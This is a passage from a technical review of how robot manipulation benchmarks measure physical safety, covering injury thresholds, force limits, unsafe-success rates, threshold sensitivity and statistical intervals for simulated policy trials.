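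Those impacts were head-on. For *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), Kirschner, Huber and colleagues ran another 1,080 impacts in which the impactor struck at 45 or 70 degrees and then sheared along the skin. Cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries occurred in 11% of impacts at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees, a statistically significant difference.

The table lists their energy thresholds for a glancing blow to the hand beside the limits that Thumm and colleagues use. Thumm and colleagues take their limits for blunt contact from the draft standard and those for the other shapes from earlier tests on pig tissue.

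| Contact with the hand | Blunt | Wedge | Corner | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | 0.49 J | 0.05 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |
| Free, head-on | 0.49 J | 2.0 J | 0.375 J | 0.9 J |
| Free, glancing | – | 2.68 J | 0.78 J | 1.10 J |

For a trapped hand, the blunt limit is about 25 times the energy at which a corner starts to break the skin. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged contact with a trapped body part. The free-hand figures for a wedge (2.0 joules) and a blunt surface (0.49 joules) don't show which is safer, because the blunt figure marks pain and the wedge figure marks open skin. Tests on dead tissue can't measure pain, and pig skin can also be thicker than the skin on the back of a human hand.

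Kirschner and colleagues attribute injury to energy density, the energy per unit of contact area. Half a joule is 0.07 joules per square centimetre when spread over the 7-square-centimetre foam disc from the pain experiments, but 5 joules per square centimetre on a corner that touches a tenth of a square centimetre. The thresholds therefore apply only to objects with a similar contact surface. The differences between the three shapes tested fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary contact area independently of shape. The corner cut skin even at the lowest energies tested, so its threshold may be lower than 0.78 joules.

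The 2026 study found no interpretable relation between measured force and injury. This is weak evidence against using force as a measure, since the sensor took a reading every 3.3 milliseconds and a hard impact can end between readings. The researchers themselves suspect that the contacts were too short.

### Human limits in scenes without people

Fan and colleagues apply a 200-newton limit to contacts in simulated kitchens that contain no people, and their severity score reaches its maximum at 400 newtons. They describe both values as simulator proxies based on ISO/TS 15066. They fixed both before testing any policy so that they couldn't tune them to the results, which is a real advantage. But 200 newtons is not the specification's limit for either the hand or the back, and a limit meant for contact with people loses much of its meaning when applied to a bottle and a shelf.

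The benchmark departs most from ISO/TS 15066 in how it uses the factor of two. The standard allows a brief blow to reach twice the force of a sustained press, whereas the benchmark counts twice the limit as severe however short the contact. Most of the benchmark's force violations are short, typically no more than 200 milliseconds, so they would count as transient under the standard's half-second rule and the doubled limit would apply. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they borrow the factor only as a scaling heuristic.

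A force measured on furniture may also differ from the force the same contact would exert on a person. By the impact formula, a knock that produces 200 newtons on a hard surface of stiffness 1,000,000 newtons per metre would produce about 55 newtons on a trapped hand, because the hand is softer. A slow push of 200 newtons would exert the full 200 newtons on either one, exceeding the hand's quasi-static limit.

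The 200-newton limit has no physical basis for objects. Pain thresholds depend on nerves and soft tissue, whereas an egg breaks when its shell cracks, which takes only a few tens of newtons between flat plates. A robot could crush an egg while staying well under the limit, and a cast-iron pan would survive far more than 200 newtons. Fan and colleagues define an optional 50-newton limit for fragile objects pressed against furniture and treat 100 newtons as severe. They justify these values as a proxy for fragility rather than with breaking tests, and many eggs would break below 50 newtons.

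The 200-newton limit is still useful for comparing how rough different policies are on the same tasks, although the comparison depends partly on where the limit is set. The limit can't show whether a trial would have hurt someone or broken the object.

### A benchmark with a simulated person

Human limits make more sense when the robot is meant to touch a person. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot that helps bathe someone lying on a nursing bed. The simulated person has a jointed skeleton and soft tissue, and the limbs move when the robot pushes them. The seven tasks are touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, touching and scrubbing the upper arm, and touching and scrubbing the abdomen. To calibrate the tissue, the team pressed a real robot arm against the forearm and abdomen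 of a medical manikin and matched the simulated curves of force against indentation to the measured ones. They reused the forearm's settings for the upper arm.

Their force limits are the slow-press values of Behrens and colleagues multiplied by 0.35. This lowers the limit from 100 newtons to 35 for the forearm and upper arm, and from 60 to 21 for the abdomen. A trial passes the safety screen if the robot completes the task, touches the correct region and keeps its peak force within the limit.

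Each method had 140 trials. A controller in which a language model chooses among scripted movements completed 102 of them (72.9%). Of those, 79 passed the screen (56.4% of all trials), and the other 23 failed it because of force. VoxPoser, which plans motion from a spatial map of the scene, completed 27.9% of its trials, and all of those passed. Its median peak force was 1.5 newtons, compared with 19.5 for the scripted controller, and it often moved too weakly to finish a push or a scrub. The vision-language-action model π0.5, which had no training on these tasks, completed one trial, in which it touched the wrong part of the body.

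The gap for the scripted controller depends almost entirely on the multiplier of 0.35, which He and colleagues describe as representative and conservative but not calibrated. With the full limits from Behrens and colleagues, 72.1% of trials pass, so the screen removes one success instead of 23.

There is a good case for a multiplier well below 1, because three-quarters of people would feel pain at the full limits. Based on Behrens and colleagues' fitted curves, the reduced limits would still hurt about 5% of people at the forearm, 11% at the upper arm and 17% at the abdomen. A single multiplier for the whole body therefore protects the abdomen least. These percentages are for healthy working-age adults pressed with a foam disc, and people who need help with bathing may have more sensitive skin and be less able to pull away.

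## Simulated trials in which the robot succeeds unsafely

In 2026, four research groups scored simulated robots both on whether they finished a task and on whether they broke a safety limit during the trial. Three of the groups counted unsafe successes, trials in which the robot met the goal condition but broke at least one limit. These made up between 6% and 56% of a policy's successes. The percentages are not directly comparable because the groups used different tasks and limits.

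### Eight limits on unchanged tasks

Fan and colleagues ran 24 policies, 18 of them on LIBERO (14,400 trials) and nine on RoboCasa-365 (8,100 trials), with three on both. They did not change the tasks, goal conditions or time limits, and they gave the policies no extra training. They scored safety afterwards from stored logs of positions, contacts and torques. Checking 600 stored trials against all the safety limits, including a new one, took 1.3 seconds on one processor core.

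Each limit is a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One formula requires the largest contact force to stay below 200 newtons throughout the trial. Evaluating it shows whether the trial met the limit and gives the lowest safety margin the trial reached. A trial is safe if no limit that applies to the task has a negative margin.

| Limit | Broken at | Full severity at | LIBERO trials that broke it | RoboCasa-365 trials that broke it |
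|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest force at any contact | 200 N | 400 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | 400 N | – | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | 400 N | – | 1.0% |
| Movement of another object | 5 mm | 10 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 30° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Downward slip in the grip | 2 cm | 5 cm | 0% | – |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | 174 N·m | 0% | 0% |
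| Arm touching itself | any contact | any contact | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of the trials to which a limit applied, and a dash means the benchmark doesn't provide the signal. No trial broke the slip or torque limit. The 200-newton limit on force at any contact also covers furniture, and the two furniture limits are set at the same value, so no trial can fail because of a furniture limit alone. The furniture limits only help to show where the force acted.

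A trial can be unsafe without excessive force. In the LIBERO suite that varies the objects' positions, 76 to 100% of the violations in unsafe successes, depending on the policy, involved pushing other objects more than 5 millimetres. In the suite that varies the goal, excessive force accounted for 46 to 82% of the violations.

### Safety rate, unsafe-success rate and severity

The safety rate is the share of all trials that break no applicable limit. The unsafe-success rate is the share of all trials that succeed but break at least one applicable limit. A policy can get a low unsafe-success rate by failing often, because the denominator includes failures. Dividing the unsafe-success rate by the success rate gives the share of successes that are unsafe, which is fairer for comparing policies of different skill.

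A yes-or-no verdict treats 201 newtons and 500 newtons alike. To separate them, Fan and colleagues define a Violation Severity Index. For each limit $L$ they choose a severe value $s$. If $\rho$ is the lowest safety margin in the trial, the severity of the violation is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,-\rho)}{|s-L|}\right).$$

With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a peak of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 and 500 newtons both score 1. Self-contact always scores 1. A trial takes the score of its worst violation, and a policy's index is the mean over all its trials, with safe trials counting as 0.

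The index therefore combines how often a policy breaks limits with how badly it breaks them. On RoboCasa-365, the policy π0 has an index of 0.318, and its successor π0.5 has an index of 0.195. Dividing each index by the policy's share of unsafe trials gives a mean severity in those trials of 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5. π0 breaks limits both more often and more severely.

The common scale also gives a score of 1 to both a plate pushed by 1 centimetre and a 400-newton blow, although Fan and colleagues warn that equal scores do not mean equal harm. Scoring these events equally probably explains the odd result that about 40% of the unsafe successes on LIBERO reach the maximum severity, compared with 18% on RoboCasa-365, where far more trials exceed the force limit but pushed objects are rarer. Because only the worst moment counts, a trial with ten hard blows can score the same as a trial with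 one.

### High success rates with frequent violations

The fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% still break a limit in 18 to 28% of their trials. MolmoAct2 has the highest success rate, 97.9%, but ranks fifth on safety, at 80.9%. VLA-Adapter is the safest, at 82.0%. With 800 trials per policy, sampling error alone is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the ranking near the top is unreliable. Some larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. For example, GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in 94.2% of trials and breaks a limit in 28.0%, while the older OpenVLA-7B succeeds in 69.4% and breaks a limit in 22.6%.

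On RoboCasa-365, where 38 to 56% of each policy's successes are unsafe, the ranking depends heavily on the measure. Five of the nine policies show the range:

| Policy | Success rate | Safety rate | Unsafe-success rate | Share of successes that are unsafe | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 38% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 47% | 0.195 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 46% | 0.255 |
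| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 56% | 0.268 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 46% | 0.233 |

π0 has the fewest unsafe successes of all nine policies and the worst severity index. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is first on success and sixth on safety, though second to sixth place on safety are all within 2 percentage points.

A better comparison is between the five policies, including GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, that started from the same set of initial states. Their success rates range from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their safety rates are all between 48.9% and 52.0%. The unsafe share of successes is also similar across the five, at 45.5% to 47.5%, so nearly half of the extra tasks that the better policies complete are completed unsafely.

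Fan and colleagues also measured how well a ranking by success predicts a ranking by safety, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they pooled all the suites, leaving out the five policies with separate initial states, the correlation was 0.53. Much of that comes from differences between suites, since a hard suite lowers both rates for everyone. Within a suite the correlation falls to 0.34, and the policy with the highest success rate was also the safest in only two of the five suites. (Moderate changes to the limits leave most of the rankings similar.)

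Failed trials broke limits more often than successful ones, 58% compared with 22%. A policy that fails less would therefore tend to break fewer limits overall, even if it handled objects no more gently.

### Apparent safety through inaction

A robot that doesn't move can inflate its safety rate because it knocks nothing over. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *ManiGuard*. They built 200 household tasks for a single arm, in six families: taking an object out of crowded tableware, putting something in a drawer, unstacking dishes or boxes, capping a container before carrying it, closing a jar before lifting it, and wiping out a dirty container before pouring food into it. Each task also has four variants that change only the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the layout or the room.

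The safety rules are true-or-false statements, such as "the container stays on the table until the lid is on". A program called a monitor checks them at every simulation step, and the trial continues after a violation. An object counts as toppled when it tilts past a threshold of 15 to 45 degrees, depending on the task, and a liquid counts as spilled once more than 15% of its simulated particles have left the container. None of the rules limits force, so a bottle slammed against a shelf would pass as long as it stayed upright and didn't fall.

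Four policies fine-tuned on safe demonstrations of these tasks broke a rule in 6 to 21% of their successful trials. π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often, in 32.0% and 31.8% of trials, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its trials and π0.5 in 17.5%. These totals depend on the mix of tasks. No policy broke a rule in the crowded-tableware family, but the fine-tuned policies each safely completed less than 2% of the drawer tasks and less than 2% of the wiping tasks.

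Peng and colleagues also tested three policies that had no training on the tasks. These policies succeeded in at most 1.8% of trials but broke no rule in 78 to 83% of them. In half to four-fifths of the trials with no broken rule, the robot never touched any of the task's objects. In trials where it did touch one, it went on to break a rule 30 to 54% of the time.

The correction is to compute the violation rate only over trials in which the robot touches a task object. The two rates are linked by

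$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{touch}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{touch}).$$

Before training, π0.5 touched an object in 41% of trials and broke a rule in 54% of those, or 22% of all trials. After training, it touched an object in 84% of trials and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all trials. The uncorrected rate, which counts all trials, fell by less than 5 percentage points, while the corrected rate, which counts only trials with contact, fell by more than half. For π0, the corrected rate also fell, but the uncorrected rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. Both rates matter, because someone deciding whether to use the trained π0 in a kitchen would also want to know that it breaks rules in more trials than before.

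The correction still gives credit to a robot that brushes a cup once and then freezes. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the share of trials that succeed without breaking a rule, which was 7.5 to 29.8% for the fine-tuned policies. This safe-success rate was also more dependable outside simulation. In 12 matched comparisons with a real arm, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88 for safe-success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates.

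Inaction can't explain much of the safety that Fan and colleagues measured. In 70 of their 81 combinations of policy and suite, the robot touched something in every trial. The highest share of trials without contact was 7.2%, for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 on RoboCasa-365. Leaving out the trials without contact changes the safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points. However, their test for action is looser than ManiGuard's, because any contact counts, even a forearm bumping the counter.

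### Whether stronger policies are safer

Success is therefore a weak guide to safety on unchanged tasks. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ForesightSafety-VLA*. They built 66 hazardous scenes in the RoboTwin simulator. Some scenes have a hot pan or a powered appliance near the robot's path. Others set a maximum contact force, a minimum clearance from a fragile object or the table edge, or a minimum distance between two arms. Some require steps in a certain order, such as steadying a container before pouring.

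Each trial is a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. (A separate cost also builds up when the robot comes close to a limit without breaking it.) Dividing the four outcomes by the totals for success and failure gives these rates:

| Model | Success rate | Share of successes that are unsafe | Share of failures that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 12.5% | 28.8% |
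| RDT | 40% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 34% | 29.4% | 48.5% |
| ACT | 32% | 37.5% | 54.4% |

The models rank in the same order in every column. Failed trials again break limits more often than successful ones, but this explains little of the gap between models. If ACT succeeded as often as OpenVLA-OFT but kept its own violation rates for successes and failures, it would break a limit in 46% of trials instead of 49%, still far more than OpenVLA-OFT's 21%. The stronger model is safer whether it succeeds or fails, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety is part of general competence in seeing, understanding and controlling motion.

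Fan and colleagues also found a positive correlation, but the two studies disagree on its strength. On LIBERO, part of the reason may be that most policies succeed in more than 90% of trials, which leaves little difference in skill that could correspond to a difference in safety. That can't be the reason on RoboCasa-365, where success ranges from 32% to 82%, a wider spread than among Lyu and colleagues' four models.

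The choice of models may matter more, because this comparison includes both a VLA model (OpenVLA-OFT) and a non-VLA model (ACT), whereas Fan and colleagues compared only VLA models. Four models are also very few for identifying a trend, although Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted six more.

I think the tasks are the likelier explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

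Avoiding a hot pan takes the same accurate seeing and reaching as the task itself, so a more skilled robot avoids it more often. But a robot that pushes a fridge door much too hard still closes it, so the excess force doesn't lower its success rate. Consistent with this account, Lyu and colleagues found that, on ten of their scenes, tighter layouts and degraded camera images reduced safe success more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did.

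The limits differ too. Most violations on RoboCasa-365 involve force or tilt, while many limits in the hazard scenes concern distance or the order of steps. Running the same policies on both sets of tasks with the same limits would separate these explanations.

### Safety inside the success condition

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes safety part of success. Sixty of its 75 tasks test physical safety. The robot has to grasp objects at a safe place, work with a simulated person, or move around clutter or a hand holding an object. The safety limits forbid contact with certain objects and cap the normal force that each gripper finger applies to delicate ones. Any violation ends the trial as a failure.

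The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 51 to 89% of trials in 11 of the 12 combinations of suite and difficulty, and in 35% when it had to grasp objects in unfamiliar orientations. OpenVLA never exceeded 22%. Collisions caused only some of the failures. In the easiest clutter tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of trials, ended 2.7% with a collision, and failed the remaining 39% without one. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object.

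A combined success rate suits a user who only wants to know how often the robot does the job properly. It can't distinguish a robot that often fails the task from one that often acts unsafely unless the benchmark also reports collisions, as this one does. Ending a trial at the first violation makes it impossible to count unsafe successes, because the robot has no chance to finish the task. ManiGuard's monitors avoid this by letting the trial continue after a violation.

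### Tasks that may force a violation

Some tasks may be impossible to finish within the limits, so their violations would reflect the task rather than the policy. Fan and colleagues try to prevent this with their task tags. A limit applies only to tasks that have every tag the limit requires and none that it excludes. For example, the tilt limit does not apply to putting a wine bottle into a rack, which requires a tilt of about 60 degrees, or to moving an empty bowl, which has nothing to spill. On average, 4.4 to 5.2 limits apply to each task, depending on the suite. Tasks of the same type share a template, and no task has a hand-made exception, which makes it harder to tune the rules to get a particular result.

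The exemption for force between the arm and furniture never keeps a trial from failing, because the ceiling on force at any contact still applies. A ceiling is reasonable, since drawers and doors shouldn't need 200 newtons, but the same ceiling applies to an accidental blow.

For each task, Fan and colleagues calculated the share of each policy's successes that were unsafe and took the lowest share as the task's floor. The floor was zero in 32 of 58 tasks, so at least one policy succeeded on each of them without any violations. It was at least 20% in 15 tasks and above 50% in four. In one of those four, the RoboCasa-365 task of moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy was unsafe. The other three were a LIBERO task of turning a knob (89.5%), moving an item from the counter to a cabinet (76.7%) and starting a microwave (57.1%).

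A violation may be avoidable even when the floor is high, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Policies trained on similar demonstrations could share the same unsafe behavior, and pressing a microwave button doesn't take 200 newtons. A floor of zero can also be luck when a policy has only a few successes on a task.

Showing that the task can be done safely is more convincing. For each of their 200 tasks, Peng and colleagues provide 40 demonstrations that reach the goal without breaking a rule. In Cui and colleagues' hardest hand-avoidance tasks, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded without collisions in 87% of trials. Neither result applies to the tasks and limits that Fan and colleagues used, but repeated attempts by a single policy provide similar evidence for one of their suites.

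### Training on pairs of successes

Fan and colleagues tested the policy π0.5 on the ten tasks in LIBERO's object-position suite in 1,600 trials, eight from each of 200 initial states. It succeeded 1,577 times, and 202 of those successes were unsafe, almost always because the robot had pushed another object by more than 5 millimetres. In 170 of the 202 cases, the policy also succeeded safely from the same initial state, so most of these violations were avoidable. For three initial states in one task, picking up a bowl next to a cookie box, every success was unsafe.

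The team then formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same initial state. They trained π0.5 on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that shifts a model towards the preferred example in each pair and away from the other. The success rate could not have determined which attempt to prefer, since both attempts in every pair succeeded.

On 200 test trials from new initial states, the safety rate rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs. Unsafe successes fell from 14.5% to 8.2% of trials, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Much of the gain came from one task, picking up a bowl that sits on a small dish. The original policy succeeded unsafely in 15 of 20 trials of that task, and the retrained versions did so in 5, 6 and 8.

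Further training on successes chosen at random left safety at 84.0%, so extra training by itself did not help. Imitating only safe successes raised it to between 86.0% and 88.0%, depending on how the team chose them. The paired method did better on average, with three runs at 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, but the lowest is only 0.5 percentage points above the best imitation result. With 200 test trials, a difference that small could easily be chance.

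The experiment shows that a policy can learn from the differences that safety labels mark between successful trials. It covers one policy, trained and tested on the same ten tasks. Nearly all of the violations also involved pushed objects, so it is still unclear whether the method would teach a robot to press less hard.

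## How thresholds and averages change the results

A safety rate depends on the limits used to decide which trials count as safe, so it could largely reflect the choice of limits. Fan and colleagues tested this by rescoring their recorded trials with other limits. Since the robots' movements were the same, the changes in the results came only from the new limits.

| Limits | LIBERO safety rate | LIBERO successes that are unsafe | RoboCasa-365 safety rate | RoboCasa-365 successes that are unsafe |
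|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 60.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
| Force 500 N | 87.0% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 25.5% |
| Object movement 50 mm | 84.5% | 13.1% | 49.3% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 79.1% | 18.6% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| All relaxed together | 94.9% | 2.4% | 81.8% | 19.0% |

On RoboCasa-365, the share of trials counted as safe depends heavily on the force limit. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 newtons classifies another 27.7% of all trials as safe, so in more than a quarter of trials the only violation was a peak force between those two values. The finding that half of the trials were unsafe therefore means little unless the 200-newton limit is reported with it.

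The finding that successful runs can include violations depends less on the thresholds, at least in RoboCasa-365's kitchens, where 19% of successes still break a limit after every limit is relaxed. On LIBERO the share drops to 2.4%, but only with a movement limit of 50 millimetres, which Fan and colleagues consider too loose to distinguish a push from a touch.

### Rankings under other limits

The order of the policies changes less than the percentages do. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of policy pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across six moderate changes, from half to 2.5 times the original limit, the average correlation with the original order was 0.84. This average slightly overstates how stable the order is, because in 33 of the 90 comparisons the new limit changed no policy's score, which counts as perfect agreement.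 Without those comparisons, the average is 0.75.

Changing the force limit reorders the policies most. Halving the limit produces a safety-rate ranking that has a correlation of 0.55 with the original, so roughly 22% of policy pairs swap places. At 500 newtons the correlation is 0.68, and the safest policy changes in all five suites (counting a new tie for first place as a change). The broad order is fairly dependable, but which policy ranks safest is not. Many policies have nearly equal safety rates, so a few changed verdicts can reorder them.

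Success rates, which benchmarks already use, also depend on limits, so the objection to safety limits applies equally to them. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that checks timed rules while a simulated robot runs, and applies it to a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates. A mug counts as placed if its centre is within 30 millimetres of the plate's centre. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 trials and π0.5 in 45. All five of π0.5's failures were within 4 millimetres of the limit, with both mugs resting on their plates. If those trials counted as successes, both policies would score 100%.

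How much a threshold matters depends on how many trials fall close to it. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026), which checks whether grasped objects would survive, rescored its recorded grasps with the contact forces halved and doubled. In one test environment, a strawberry accounted for about two-thirds of the change from halving, because the recorded forces on it were close to its damage threshold. The study also plots each successful trial by the ratio of contact force to damage threshold and marks the band within 25% of the threshold to show which verdicts a small change would reverse.

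### Requiring a violation to last

A persistence rule counts a violation only if the measurement stays over the limit for several readings in a row. When Fan and colleagues required two consecutive control steps (100 milliseconds) above 200 newtons, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 disappeared. The 15 LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% then broke a limit in 10 to 22% of trials, down from 18 to 28%. On RoboCasa-365, 26 to 46% of successes were still unsafe, depending on the policy. The new safety ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the original, slightly higher than when the limit was raised to 500 newtons.

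In *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stopped a trial and counted it as a failure after three consecutive force readings above 30 newtons. They required three readings to avoid reacting to sensor noise. They tested three VLA models under this rule on eight contact-heavy tasks from LIBERO and ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark. Average success was 9.86%, and the best pairing of model and task reached 54%. They then added an adaptor, in which a second vision-language model adjusts how stiffly the arm holds its position and a fast control loop softens the arm further when measured forces get too high. Average success rose to 17.29%.

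Kim and colleagues call this kind of measure a force-constrained success rate and note that its meaning depends on the threshold and the sensor's quality. It also depends on the sampling rate, since three readings span 2 milliseconds at 1,000 readings a second but 100 milliseconds at 20. Zhang and colleagues also monitor the force along each axis, so a push of 29 newtons on all three axes, 50 newtons in total, would presumably pass.

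Persistence rules can discard real impacts, because these can be as brief as noise. The 500-newton blow on a hard surface in the earlier worked example lasts 3.1 milliseconds, so it cannot span two consecutive readings at 20 hertz. A two-step rule always discards it but keeps a slow press of 210 newtons. Noise is also a weaker reason to use these rules in simulation, where a sensor has no electrical noise unless someone adds it, although the physics engine can produce false spikes.

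A rule with two force limits can allow brief, moderate contact while still catching short, high spikes. On the LIBERO task of turning on a stove and placing a moka pot on it, Mensah and Kress-Gazit first applied a flat limit of 140 newtons. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded it in 42 of 49 successes and π0.5 in 47 of 50, always while a finger pressed the stove button. The second rule required the force to stay below 280 newtons throughout and to return below 140 within half a second. Violations fell to 15 of 49 for OpenVLA-OFT and 12 of 50 for π0.5. Most were long presses, but some were single-step spikes above 280 newtons, which a rule that counts only sustained force would have missed. π0.5 violated the first rule more often than OpenVLA-OFT and the second less often, but with 50 trials each, neither difference is large enough to show which policy is gentler.

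### Equal averages with different tails

Suppose two policies each run 100 trials. Policy A reaches a peak force of 60 newtons in every trial. Policy B reaches 50 newtons in 96 trials and 300 newtons in the other four. The table uses the earlier index for severity, which rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400.

| Summary of peak force | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 N | 60 N |
| Median | 60 N | 50 N |
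| 95th percentile | 60 N | 50 N |
| 99th percentile | 60 N | 300 N |
| Worst trial | 60 N | 300 N |
| Share of trials above 200 N | 0% | 4% |
| Mean severity of violations | – | 0.5 |

Policies A and B have the same mean force, but B occasionally hits very hard. B has the lower median and 95th percentile, while A has the lower 99th percentile, worst-trial force and share of trials above 200 newtons. Changing the limit to 55 newtons would reverse the order on that last measure, because A would exceed it in every trial and B in only 4%.

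Mean severity covers only the trials with violations, so it can rise even when a policy becomes safer. If a policy has ten violations at 220 newtons and ten at 400, its mean severity is 0.55. If training then removes the ten milder violations, the mean rises to 1.

Simulated trials in *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) show the same disagreements. A robot arm traced the inner edge of a rubber ring with a thin probe and was supposed to keep the force below 60 newtons. Each policy had 50 trials, with 300 readings per trial. The PAC-ACT policy is the imitation learner ACT with further training that penalises excess force.

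| Measure | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | PAC-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean force | 38.7 N | 12.3 N | 33.0 N | 3.9 N |
| Largest force | 8,453 N | 3,145 N | 7,349 N | 121 N |
| Readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Trials with a reading above 60 N | 20% | 56% | 88% | 6% |

PAC-ACT comes first in every row, but ACT has the highest mean force and the second-lowest share of trials above the limit. ACT's violations are concentrated in ten trials, with about 69 high readings each. π0.5 has a similar total, spread over 44 trials with about 17 each. Pang and colleagues also report a "median peak force" of 105 newtons for ACT and 8 for π0.5. These can't be medians of the trials' peaks, because ACT stayed below 60 newtons in 80% of trials and π0.5 exceeded 60 in 88%.

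A mean over time also understates brief impacts. One reading of 500 newtons in a 300-step trial with no other contact gives a mean of 1.7 newtons. The worst case may instead depend on a single unusual event, and it can rise but never fall as a benchmark adds trials. ACT's worst case of 8,453 newtons came from pushing the probe into a rigid table.

High percentiles are less sensitive to one odd trial, but they can leave out the hardest contacts, which matter most. In *ContactRL* (2025), a real robot arm took small objects from people's hands in 360 trials, and the peak force stayed under 7 newtons in 95% of them. The 95% figure does not show how high the force went in the other trials, of which there were about 18. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that averages cannot describe rare or severe outcomes, and recommends also reporting the worst observed outcome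 and the severity of violations.

### Confidence intervals and rare events

A success rate or safety rate is a proportion, and the textbook interval for a proportion works badly near 0% and 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty at about 19 percentage points either way for a 90% success rate over 10 trials, so the interval would reach 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

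$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the range of plausible true success rates after 10 trials. Nine successes give a range of 60 to 98%, and zero successes give 0 to 28%. The same arithmetic applies to violations, so a policy with no violations in 10 trials could still break a limit in more than a quarter of future trials.

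Fan and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their rates. In one LIBERO task, picking up a bowl next to a cookie box, OpenVLA-7B succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and was safe in 7, which gives a 95% interval of 18 to 57% for its safety rate. Over all 200 trials in the suite, its safety rate was 78%, with an interval of 72 to 83%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) points out that pooling tasks in this way assumes their outcomes are exchangeable, even though some tasks are much harder than others. The pooled interval therefore describes that mix of tasks and may not hold for another. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the relevant count for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects tested.

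Force data are skewed and often have one cluster for successes and another for failures, so Fan and colleagues use a bootstrap for means. A program draws trials at random from the recorded set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It computes the mean of the new set, repeats both steps 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. The program should draw whole trials rather than single readings, because readings within a trial depend on one another. Pang and colleagues, for example, have 15,000 readings per policy but only 50 independent attempts.

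A bootstrap can't account for blows that are missing from the sample. If Policy B from the example runs only 20 trials, there is a 44% chance that none of them contains a 300-newton blow. In that case every recorded peak is 50 newtons, every resample has a mean of 50, and the bootstrap interval has zero width, although the true mean is 60. The Wilson interval for the violation rate in the same 20 trials runs from 0 to 16%, which includes the true 4%.

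*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists methods, including Hoeffding's inequality, that are valid for any number of trials when scores lie between 0 and 1. They suit a capped severity score but not raw force, which has no upper bound. Their intervals are wide, and with 20 trials Hoeffding's extends 0.30 on either side of the mean.

About 100 trials are enough to estimate a single rate to within 10 percentage points. The Toyota Research Institute team described in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* runs 50 trials per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. Measuring rare events takes far more trials. A violation that occurs in 1% of trials has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 trials, and it takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a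 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about 2,300 trials per policy.

Graded scores and early stopping can reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method that checks the evidence as trials come in and works with scores other than pass or fail. This helps in comparing typical behaviour, but no stopping rule can detect a hard impact that hasn't yet occurred in the trials.

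### Single combined scores

A single number is convenient for a leaderboard. Lyu and colleagues define a safety-adjusted success rate, which gives each safe success a weight that shrinks as its safety cost grows:

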